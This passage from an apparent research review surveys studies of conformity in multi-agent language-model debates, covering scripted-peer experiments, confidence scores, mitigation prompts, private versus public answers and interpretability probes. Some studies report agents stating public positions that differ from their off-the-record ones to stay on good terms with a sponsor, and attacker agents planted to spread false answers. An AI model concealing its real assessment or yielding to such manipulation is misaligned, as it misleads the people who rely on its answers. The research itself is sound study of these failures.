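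In a live debate, a confident peer may also be right more often and argue better, so it is hard to tell which of these changed a model's answer. With scripted peers, researchers can attach the same confident sentence to a right answer and to a wrong one. They can also make all the peers right or all of them wrong, to measure the same model's resistance to wrong answers and receptivity to right ones.

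### Peers who are all right or all wrong

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that call for logic or careful reading. They gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 families. In separate runs, each model answered alone, after six peers who all gave the right answer, and after six peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows seven of the open models.

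| Model | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right | Right answers lost when peers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 99% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 61% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% | 9% |

Qwen2-7B adopted almost any answer its peers agreed on, while Llama 3.1 70B adopted very few. In general, the models that accepted the most corrections also abandoned the most right answers. GPT-4o abandoned 24% of its right answers when its peers were wrong.

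Weng and colleagues also varied how the peers had answered earlier questions. When the peers had been right earlier and then gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o went wrong on 38% of the questions it could answer alone. When the peers had been wrong earlier and then gave the right answer, Llama 3 70B went wrong on 70% of such questions and Llama 3.1 405B on 43%. Weng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to distrust the group. A prompt full of wrong answers might also make a model less accurate for other reasons, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the Llama models rejected right answers they would have given alone, which is the opposite of capitulation and just as harmful.

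The researchers then asked two of the models why they had changed their answers. Llama 3 70B's explanations acknowledged the other models' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's in only 7 of 260. In every case the answer had changed with the peers' messages, so the difference probably reflects how each model describes its own behaviour more than how much its peers affected it.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with six peers. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making all six wrong raised the share of right answers lost from 16% to 63%, while making all six right raised the share of wrong answers corrected only from 33% to 52%.

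The baseline accounts for some of this gap. The split group already favours the right answer by three votes to one, so going from three right peers to six is a smaller step than going from three to none. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder. When Weng and colleagues compare each model's answers with those it gave alone, corrections exceed losses in percentage terms for six of the seven models.

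### A unanimous wrong group against 23 models

The broadest test, in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), covers 23 open models from 19 families, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA contains short factual questions for which the model has to supply the name, date or number itself. The researchers took the questions each model had answered correctly alone and asked them again, this time with up to four "other AI assistants" giving a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched to that answer.

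| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When a model dropped its answer after four plain statements from peers, it switched to the peers' answer 84% to 89% of the time. If the models were generally unstable, their new answers would have varied more. But the experiment had no control condition without peers, so a small part of the switching may be due to asking again with a longer prompt.

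Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses made up about 12% of correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. They therefore looked separately at correct answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 15% of these on MMLU and 34% on GPQA. This filter also removes some answers that the model knew but gave up after one peer disagreed, so the rate at which models abandon answers they know probably lies between these figures and those in the table.

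Switching rates varied far more between models than between conditions. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat switched 2% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat 84%. The rate was almost uncorrelated with the number of active parameters (0.01), but it fell as accuracy rose (−0.64). Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation with accuracy was stronger, at −0.92, so models yielded most on the subjects where they were least accurate. One of the newest models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, abandoned 3% of its correct answers on MMLU, but 24% on GPQA and 44% on SimpleQA.

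Other studies agree about the role of knowledge but differ on the effect of model size. Weng and colleagues found that the share of answers Qwen2 kept through both kinds of peer history rose from 20% at 7 billion parameters to 58% at 72 billion. Hu and Qu found that larger Qwen2.5 models yielded more, across sizes from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models usually have more knowledge, which may explain Weng and colleagues' result, but size alone doesn't seem to keep a model from yielding. None of these experiments included a leading model of late 2026. The most capable models tested were probably GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and the newest of Hussain and Nielbo's mid-sized models.

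### Do confident messages win?

In Hussain and Nielbo's test, models switched to a peer's answer less often when the peer was "absolutely certain" than when it just stated its answer. This held for 21 of the 23 models on MMLU and on GPQA, and for all 23 on SimpleQA.

An earlier experiment had found that models conform more when their peers sound confident. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (a different team from the one that trained agents to weight answers by confidence), adapted Asch's procedure for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B. The model answered last, after up to nine participants had given the same wrong answer. Neutral phrases such as "I think it is Kings" produced more conformity than the bare answer, and confident ones such as "Kings, of course" produced still more. Hesitant phrases had less effect than neutral ones on Llama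 3 and Gemma 2, but more on Mistral and Qwen2.

The two studies used different models, and those in the later study were larger. The wording may also matter. Hussain and Nielbo's plain peers each phrased the answer a little differently, while the four peers who expressed certainty all used the same sentence, so they may have looked less like four separate opinions. Hu and Qu's results give this some support, since six copies of one sentence persuaded models less often than a single copy did (75% against 92%). Until someone tries both sets of wordings on the same models, one can say only that a confident tone sometimes helps and sometimes backfires.

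In the test of whether giving a reason makes models yield more often, the peers' "reason" was the sentence "It aligns with the standard interpretation", which would fit any answer. It raised conformity by 2.1 points on MMLU, 0.1 on GPQA and 3.2 on SimpleQA, and on MMLU it made only 14 of the 23 models yield more often. Hussain and Nielbo think the models took the sentence as evidence. If so, some models treat a reason as evidence even when it contains none, and a format that only asks agents for a reason would allow such sentences.

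### Confidence scores

A confidence score may be more useful than a confident tone, as long as the score is higher when the answer is right. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) tested this in live debates between GPT-4o-mini and either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Each message included a score from 0 to 100, which was either the agent's own estimate or the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

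Models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers corrected the scores using questions with known answers. One method, Platt scaling, turns a raw score *s* into 1 / (1 + e^−(*As* + *B*)), with *A* and *B* fitted so that the result matches how often answers with that score are right. If answers with a raw score of 95 are right 70% of the time, the peer sees a score of about 70.

On MMLU, debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama reached 78.3% accuracy without confidence scores, 83.3% with corrected probabilities, and 83.1% with corrected self-reported scores. Some of the gain came from how the system settled debates that ended in disagreement. Without confidence scores it picked an answer at random, and with them it took the more confident agent's answer. The scores also helped during the debate, since the accuracy of Llama's own final answers rose from 76.7% to 83.4%. However, Llama thinking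 step by step alone reached 82.0%, close to the debates with confidence scores, and on a set of long calculations Phi-4 alone beat every version of the debate.

*CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of two-agent debates about cause and effect, also reports that models changed their answers more often when their opponent was more confident. This is only a correlation, since more confident opponents may have had better arguments. After changing their answers, agents often became more confident in the new one. In Hu and Qu's experiment, models that had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one gave the wrong one an average probability of 0.92. A later agent that sees this number could mistake it for strong independent support for an answer that the first agent only copied. Lin and Hooi fitted their correction to first-round answers, before any copying, so it may not hold for later rounds. Scores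 from round 0 are probably safer to show.

Scores based on probabilities may also be least reliable for objections. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-4o-mini agents, which saw no scores, argue over the merits of student essays while GPT-5-mini graded the arguments. The best correlation between word probabilities and argument quality was 0.39 for the agent defending the essay and 0.27 for its critic. The same team's *The Confident Liar* (2026), which seems to use the same essays, reports how well the probabilities identified seriously flawed arguments. When a flawed argument was paired with a sound one, the probabilities ranked the two correctly 80% of the time for the defending agent and 63% for the critic, where guessing would give 50%.

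A good score helps only if agents use it sensibly. The training in Zhu and colleagues' *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* addresses the worry that they won't.

### What resistance costs

Hussain and Nielbo mainly asked whether a prompt can protect a model's right answers without making it unresponsive to correction. They tried six methods, testing each separately with a unanimously wrong group and a unanimously right one. Four of the methods were adapted from earlier proposals by Weng and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. The table shows the change in resistance, then the change in receptivity, in percentage points.

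| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate: one of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5, −3.7 | −0.7, −3.7 | +0.1, −1.0 |
| Question Distillation: focus on the question and ignore how the peers framed their answers | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona: be a confident, independent expert | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
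| Reflection: reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration: change only for a specific reason why the peers are right | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |
| Reasoning first: work through the question step by step, then answer | +2.6, +2.2 | +4.7, −10.0 | +5.9, −7.3 |

Apart from reasoning, every method that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. On a plot of receptivity against resistance, the first five methods and the unmodified prompt fall close to a downward-sloping line for each set of questions (*R*² between 0.80 and 0.90). Hussain and Nielbo call this line a frontier. They argue that it arises because a model forced to answer immediately has only its own leaning and the peers' claim to go on. An instruction can change how much weight the model gives each, but it doesn't provide a new way to tell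 which is right.

Earlier work had already shown the drawback of resistance. When Weng and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B independent personas, the models kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones when all the peers were right. Qu and colleagues found that asking models to reflect after the exchange made them less likely to change their answers at all.

The line is based on only six points, and some methods trade off resistance and receptivity better than others. On MMLU, Question Distillation raised resistance slightly more than Anchored Reconsideration and reduced receptivity about half as much, although the margins of error overlap. A designer can therefore limit the loss of receptivity by choosing a better prompt, but all of these prompts reduce it to some extent.

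Whether more resistance is worth less receptivity depends on how often an agent is alone with the right answer and how often it is alone with a wrong one. On MMLU, reflection raises resistance by 7.9 points but lowers receptivity by 15.3, so it improves an agent's accuracy only if the agent is alone with the right answer at least 1.9 times as often as with a wrong one. In a competent group, an agent is normally alone with a wrong answer more often. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, exactly one is right on 0.6% of questions, and exactly one is wrong on 41%. Shared errors make a lone right agent more common, but they would have to be very frequent to reverse the comparison.

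Anchored Reconsideration comes closest to the idea behind structured critique formats. Its failure shows that telling a model to have a reason is not enough, but the experiment did not test a structured critique format. The model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so it had nowhere to write down the "specific reason" it was told to have. Its peers had also given no reasons for it to examine.

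### Working out the answer first

Reasoning first was the only method that raised both averages on MMLU, although neither gain was statistically significant. The pattern became clearer when Hussain and Nielbo split the subjects into 20 where one can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, and 37 that depend mainly on recall.

| MMLU subjects | Resistance | Receptivity |
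|---|---|---|
| Answers can be worked out | 70.7% → 77.9% | 62.9% → 72.5% |
| Mainly recall | 76.3% → 77.1% | 57.9% → 56.7% |

Both gains were significant on the first group of subjects, though the gain in receptivity was only just significant. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the general pattern, which would normally be a reason for doubt. However, a rater who knew nothing about the results then applied their written criterion and agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects.

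Reasoning did not have this double benefit on the other two sets. SimpleQA questions require facts that cannot be calculated. GPQA questions can often be worked out, but these models answered only 37% of them correctly on their own, and a faulty derivation does not protect a model from a wrong majority. The method therefore seems to work only on questions that the model can solve.

However, the gain in receptivity may have little to do with the peers. The models originally answered with a single letter, without working. A model that gets a physics problem wrong this way may well solve it once it can calculate, whatever its peers say, and the test would count that as accepting a correction. Running the models with reasoning but no peers would show how much of the gain came from this. Either way, an agent that can work out or test an answer should do so before it reads anyone else's, which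 is much like Shu's advice about outside checks.

### Pressure without a speaker

Hu and Qu's main result was that a wrong answer, repeated without being attributed to any speaker, overturned 67% of right answers. This didn't establish what the models were responding to, and Hu and Qu ran several more versions of the experiment on the same six small models.

Six neutral reminders to read carefully led models to abandon 20% of their right answers, so extra text alone explains only a small part of the effect. Repeating an option that didn't exist, such as "E" on a question with four options, led them to abandon only 15%. Rephrasing the wrong answer each time made almost no difference (66%). In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the effect persisted when the models had to answer without seeing a list of options (75%). The models were evidently responding to the proposed answer and not just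 to a letter or a repeated phrase.

Presenting the same wrong answer as a retrieved reference raised the rate to 80%, about as high as with a panel of experts. Presenting it as a "corrupted log" still gave a rate of 68%. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, introducing the text as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97% to 52%. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat whatever is in the prompt as evidence and give it more weight when it looks like a source. If so, this is what Deutsch and Gerard call informational influence, but the random string still overturned about half of the models' right answers, which suggests that the models don't weigh evidence very well.

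The number of speakers was a poor predictor of how often a model yielded. On these two models, a wrong answer that appeared once with no speaker overturned 92% of right answers, while the same answer overturned 51% when it came from one named person and 63% when it came from six different people. High initial confidence gave little protection. The repeated wrong answer still overturned between 52% and 70% of the answers that a model had given with a probability above 0.99.

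Zhu and colleagues' comparison of training stages fits this account. In all four model families, the base version, trained only to continue text, conformed more than the version trained to follow instructions. If training on human feedback were the main cause of conformity, the base version would be expected to conform less. A simpler explanation for its conformity is that after five participants have said "B", another "B" is a likely continuation of the text.

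### Group labels and allies

The experiments on track records and titles showed that labels have some influence of their own. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) likewise found that models followed a speaker more when other peers endorsed it or when it was described as influential, though the size of the effect varied greatly between models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked whether it matters that a peer belongs to the same group as the model.

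They tested 12 open models on nine tasks with seven scripted peers. The group labels distinguished AI assistants from humans, different model families, or arbitrary "Blue" and "Green" groups. In some versions, one peer, the ally, gave the right answer while the others agreed on a wrong one. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group. With no group labels and no ally, they adopted it 13.3% of the time.

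| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models followed their own group more and the other group less. This effect was largest with the meaningless colours, where conformity to the other colour fell to 4.2%. Conformity to a majority of humans, however, did not differ significantly from the unlabelled baseline.

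An ally made little difference when it belonged to the same group as the majority. An ally from the other group strengthened the effect of the labels, so a correct answer from an outsider made a model more likely to go along with its own group's mistake. Perhaps the labels stand out more when both appear in the prompt. Among Asch's students, by contrast, one ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

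In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, an ally helped: replacing one of four wrong peers with a right one lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. That ally faced three opponents and no model had a group label, whereas Soffer and colleagues' ally faced at least six opponents. The dissenter's answer also matters. The Devil's Advocate method breaks up the majority with a second wrong answer, and it had no reliable effect on resistance in the 23 models, although Zhu and colleagues had found it effective, mainly for Llama 3 and Gemma 2. A designer who assigns an agent to dissent can't know in advance whether its answer will be right.

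Soffer and colleagues also repeated their tests with step-by-step reasoning. Conformity to the unlabelled majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the effects of group labels were no longer significant. They did not test majorities that were correct, so it is unknown whether reasoning also made the models less receptive to correct peers.

### Hiding who wrote what

The simplest label in a debate separates the agent's own earlier answer from its peers' answers. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li extend their counting rule to allow for this. When an agent disagrees with its one peer, it adds a weight *w*(own) to the count for its own answer and *w*(peer) to the count for the peer's. The probability that it adopts the peer's answer, minus the probability that it keeps its own, is then

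[(count for the peer's answer − count for its own) + (*w*(peer) − *w*(own))] / new total count,

where the two counts are those from before the exchange.

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for each answer and gives its peer a weight of 3 and itself a weight of 1. Adding the weights brings the counts to 6 for the peer's answer and 4 for its own, so it adopts the peer's answer 60% of the time and keeps its own 40%. The 20-point difference comes entirely from the unequal weights. In a group of identical agents, the difference between the old counts averages out to zero, because either agent could have given either answer. Any gap that remains on average is a bias towards one of the labels.

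Choi and colleagues looked for this gap in live debates among five copies of the same model (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or GPT-OSS-20B). On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. When the researchers removed the labels, so that the agent couldn't tell which answer was its own, the figures became 51% and 49%. The labels shifted the balance towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

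Choi and colleagues' result seems to contradict Batra and colleagues, who found that models give extra weight to text labelled as their own. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels, while Choi and colleagues removed them, which may also have removed a cue that the agent should respond to its peer. The result fits better with Hu and Qu's finding that an answer without a speaker persuades more than one from a named person. In Hu and Qu's study, however, only the other side was anonymous, and models could still see which answer was their own.

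Making answers anonymous reduced harmful changes more than helpful ones in most of the tests. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it cut right-to-wrong changes by 64% when the peer was wrong, and wrong-to-right changes by 15% when the peer was right. These relative reductions aren't directly comparable with the points in Hussain and Nielbo's table, but they suggest a much better trade-off than any of the instructions there. The method also only requires changing the prompt. It would be less useful in a group with one much stronger model, because the other models couldn't tell which answer came from it.

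### What a script leaves out

Scripted peers are fairly artificial opponents. They usually state an answer without showing their working, so a model can't find the step where they went wrong, whereas agent A could have caught 17 × 4 = 58. Hussain and Nielbo's prompt also leaves out the model's own first answer. An agent in a debate normally sees its first answer and the reasoning behind it, which could make it hold to that answer more firmly or, as Choi and colleagues' results suggest, defer more readily.

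The experimenter also decides how often the group is wrong. A model that faces a unanimous wrong group on every question it can answer will look fragile, even if it would seldom face one in practice. The rates in these experiments apply to a given situation, so a forecast for a real system must also account for how often its agents get into that situation.

Most importantly, scripted peers never change their minds. An agent that stands alone against four others can't alter the majority vote, whether it yields or not. Its resistance can help the group only if it persuades someone in a later round, and its yielding matters only if it would otherwise have persuaded others of a wrong answer. Neither can happen when the experimenter has written the other participants' replies in advance.

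## Private answers and internal states of models that yield

An agent that adopts its peers' answer may have given up its own, or it may only have stopped stating it. A private ballot would recover the original answer in the second case but not in the first. The agent's explanation is little help in telling which happened, since Batra and colleagues found that the new answer is often in place before the agent writes any reasoning. Researchers have therefore asked agents again in private and examined the models' internal states.

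### Asking again in private

Baltaji and colleagues assigned nationalities to GPT-3.5-Turbo agents. Each agent answered a survey question alone, discussed it in a group of five, and then answered it alone again.

In debates that began with four agents against one, the lone dissenter returned to its original opinion 47% of the time when asked privately afterwards. During the debate, an average of 43% of these dissenters' answers had differed from that opinion, which looks like the public conformity of the students in Asch's experiments. The other 53% of dissenters had changed their private opinion, about half of them to the group's final opinion.

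However, private opinions also shifted in groups that started out unanimous, where 29% of agents gave a different private opinion after the debate. Across all debates, 16% of final private opinions matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything that anyone had said. Baltaji and colleagues did not run a control without peers, and an agent whose opinions change this much can seem to be withholding its opinion when its public and private answers differ only by chance.

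*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much stronger models. Two agents discussed a decision, such as whether to promote an employee. At each turn, they made a public statement and an off-the-record one that the other agent would not see. The public and off-the-record positions of the agent under study normally differed about 3% of the time. When the prompt gave this agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a debt to a sponsor, the positions differed 40% of the time. This rate was about 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one off-the-record reply, an agent said it had sided with the committee partly to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient.

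This is clear withholding, but the off-the-record answer may not be the agent's real view. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat it only as a second output to compare with the first. A promise of confidentiality is another instruction in the prompt, and a model may confess because confessions usually follow such promises in human writing.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports even more silence in larger groups. Twenty agents discussed a policy, and 16 of them had prompts stating that they privately opposed it. Across eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 64% and 94% of these opponents conformed in public. Removing both the instruction to fit in and the description of apparent public support lowered the range to between 52% and 92%.

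These rates are hard to compare with the others. YS scored messages by keywords and counted neutral ones as conforming. The private opinions came from the prompt, and YS checked them only before the discussion. The results show that agents often fail to voice an opinion they have been given, but they don't show that the agents still hold that opinion after the discussion.

### When the private answer changes first

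Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the reverse of withholding. Ten agents chatted about a factual question for 16 rounds, and one or three of them were instructed to argue for the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate call. A judge model labelled these private answers and the public messages. The six models were Hy3-preview, Qwen3.5-Flash, Mistral-Small-3.2, Gemma-4 26B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B.

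The share of agents that ended with the false answer in private rose from 0.6% without an attacker to 45% with one and 61% with three. With three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately after 52% of their turns but supported it in the public chat in only 20%. When an agent's private answer was false, it ignored the claim in its public message 37% of the time, endorsed it 34%, hedged 21% and rejected it 7%.

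The format probably explains part of this gap, since agents in an open chat don't have to state an answer. Huang and colleagues reply that agents with the true answer rejected the false claim in 62% of their turns, so agents speak up when they have a view. But an agent that agrees with a claim may have nothing to add, because it sees nothing to correct.

The private question originally asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so some agents might have been summarizing the discussion. When the researchers instead asked the same agents for their own answer, 86% of the false answers remained. The agents could also tell the two questions apart, since in 14% of cases an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own.

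Asking an agent privately removes the audience, but the agent still has the last five rounds of chat in its prompt, in which three attackers could have pushed the false answer 15 times. Hu and Qu found that six repetitions with no speaker overturned most right answers in small models, so repeated text may account for some of what looks like private persuasion. Huang and colleagues therefore define an agent's private belief as the answer it gives from its current context.

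An agent's public statements may also affect its private answers. Among agents that spoke first in a round and had held the true answer, 28% of those that endorsed the false claim gave the false answer in private after the round, compared with 2% of those that corrected it. If stating an answer leads an agent to adopt it, a group can tolerate less withholding, as in Mansuri and colleagues' model. But agents that were already wavering may have been more likely to endorse the false claim.

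The prompts may explain why these studies' findings differ. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave an agent a role with its own priorities and a reason to hide disagreement, and YS wrote the private opinion into the prompt, so in both cases the private view had text to support it. Huang and colleagues' agents had only their knowledge of the fact to help them resist a steady stream of claims. Knowing most of the answers didn't guarantee that a model would resist. On one set of questions, Hy3-preview and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers beforehand, but with three attackers they ended up giving the false answer to 25% and 80% of those questions, respectively.

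### Reading a fact that nobody stated

Researchers can get evidence from a model's internal states without asking it another question. Language models process text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every position in the text. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) searched these activations for signs of the reasoning behind an answer the agent had abandoned.

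Ni and Zou used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is. The agent has to get from the building to Spain, and then to Madrid. Spain is the intermediate fact, or "bridge", and nobody mentions it in the conversation. The agent answers once alone and again after three scripted peers all give a wrong answer, such as Rome. If it then says Rome while its activations still point to Spain, they call it a silent dissenter.

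The researchers chose the bridge after failing to read the answer itself. In an earlier test, a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular letter on a multiple-choice question, whatever their own answer was. In 1,000 cases, the reading never ranked the agent's own letter first, so it couldn't detect a difference the researchers knew was there.

They compared two tools for reading the bridge. The logit lens takes the activations *h* from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for possible next words. It computes *W* · norm(*h*), where norm is a standard rescaling and *W* is the matrix that produces the scores. This can miss information that the middle layers store in a different form from the last one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, therefore first translates the activations using a matrix *J*, and computes *W* · norm(*Jh*). *J*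 describes how a small change at that layer alters the last layer, averaged over ordinary text.

A reading counts as a hit if the bridge is among the 100 highest-ranked words or word pieces, out of at least 128,000. The score is the hit rate for the original bridge minus the rate for an unrelated one. If Spain makes the top 100 in 60% of readings and an unrelated country does in 5%, the score is 0.55. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before running the main tests on it.

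| Model | Agents that gave in | Bridge score in those agents | Gave in, own first answer hidden | Bridge score in those agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still clearly represented their original bridge. The traces were usually faint, though. With a cut-off at the top 10 words instead of the top 100, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. Giving in also weakened the signal. The score was 11% lower in Qwen3.5-4B, about 50% lower in Qwen3.6-27B and 72% lower in Gemma than when peers agreed with the agent on the same questions. The logit lens gave scores of at most 0.06 for the agents that gave in.

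For the last two columns, the researchers replaced the agent's first answer with "(answer submitted)". Agents that gave in still represented the bridge, so they can't simply have derived it from "Madrid" in their earlier reply. But they could work it out again from the question, since reading about the Sagrada Família may be enough to make an agent represent Spain. This weakens the comparison with a person who privately keeps an opinion.

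Hiding the first answer also made three of the models somewhat or much more likely to give in, while Llama-3.1-8B became less likely to. Hussain and Nielbo's prompt left out the first answer too, so their rates might overstate how often some models would yield in a real debate.

A low score isn't evidence of persuasion either. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a specific wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the bridge score dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other three models. The order gave the agents no reason to change their minds, but they could obey it without working out the answer, so there was no bridge to read.

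### Pushing the model back towards its answer

A trace in the activations may have no effect on what the model does. Ni and Zou tested this by adding the J-lens direction for the original bridge to the activations of agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer then became the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added the direction for an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and the margins of error just met. Adding the bridge direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction for the answer itself worked in all four models.

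The Qwen agents could therefore still infer Madrid from Spain if something made Spain prominent enough. But the researchers added that prominence themselves, so this doesn't show that the existing trace was influencing the agents. The researchers also chose the strength of the intervention after seeing which one worked best.

The signal weakened as the debate went on. Ni and Zou followed Qwen3.5-4B agents that yielded in every round, and the score fell from 0.86 in round 1 to 0.54 in round 3. They also ran free debates among three copies of each model. Only Llama produced enough agents that moved from a right answer to a peer's wrong one to score, and there were just 29. Their score was 0.20, higher than with scripted peers and about the same as for agents that kept their answer against a wrong peer.

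In the first round of free debate, a vote based on hidden traces read with the J-lens was less accurate than a vote based on stated answers, which suggests that the traces are not a reliable record of better judgment. The J-lens vote was right 70% of the time for Qwen3.6-27B, against 78% for the ordinary vote, and it was also slightly worse for the other three models. It did better only in later rounds for Qwen3.6-27B, when many agents switched to answers that no peer had given, for reasons Ni and Zou could not explain.

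The test also covers a narrow set of questions, because the models knew both steps and the full answer for only 3% to 9% of the facts available.

### Where peer pressure enters the network

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) looked for the point in the network where peers' messages change the answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly on its own with more than 80% confidence. When three named models argued for the same wrong answer, it changed its answer on 76% of the questions.

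The researchers located the change with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran each question with and without the peers' messages, copied the activations at one layer from the run without peers into the run with them, and checked whether the right answer returned. Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because the peers' messages could still change the answer in later layers. Patching at layer 18 or above restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The peers' messages must therefore change the answer between about layers 14 and 18, roughly the middle of the network's 32 layers. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

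Within those layers, the effect came from attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on other parts of the text. Batra and colleagues tested this more directly by blocking attention to the peers' messages. This removed all of the messages' measured influence in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only 80% of it in Qwen3.5-9B. Three quarters of the Qwen model's layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary instead of using attention, so a monitor that tracked only attention would miss part of the influence.

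Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained a simple classifier to read the right answer from activations recorded without peer pressure. On activations recorded under pressure, it found the right answer only 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The wrong answer had thus replaced the right one inside the model, which doesn't fit the idea that the model knows the right answer but doesn't say it. This is compatible with Ni and Zou's results, because a model can still represent Spain after its representation of the final answer has changed to Rome. The question of whether a model was "really" persuaded may therefore have no single answer.

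When one of the three peers argued for the right answer, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 5% of questions instead of 76%. When that peer stated the right answer without arguing for it, the figure was 13%, so most of the reduction came from seeing the answer.

### Is training for agreeableness the cause?

Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models, which have not been trained on human feedback, usually yield to peer pressure at least as often as the finished versions. This is evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that such training is the main cause of capitulation. The study compared base and finished models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on questions that both versions answered confidently alone. Across three kinds of peer pressure, the base model yielded at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the peers' messages appeared as the model's own earlier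 replies, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B switched on 92% of questions and the finished version on 38%. Both exceptions came from Mistral, whose base model still switched on 58% and 96% of questions in those two comparisons. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found a difference in the same direction with their version of Asch's experiment.

In a second result, Llama-3.1-8B switched its answer on 76% of questions when arguments from three wrong peers arrived in a user's message, but on 98% when the same arguments appeared as its own earlier replies or as the output of a tool. The gap was wider when one of four peers was right, with 13% switching for the user's message and 60% for its own replies. A habit of pleasing users would produce the opposite order, so this counts against the idea that agents defer to peers because debate prompts deliver peers' answers in a user's message.

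Models can therefore capitulate without being trained to be agreeable, though such training may still have an effect. The finished models had been trained on both example answers and human preferences, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Preference training could make a model more agreeable while training on example answers makes it more resistant. Kumarappan and Mujoo cite a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues in which preference training amplifies a tendency that the base model already has.

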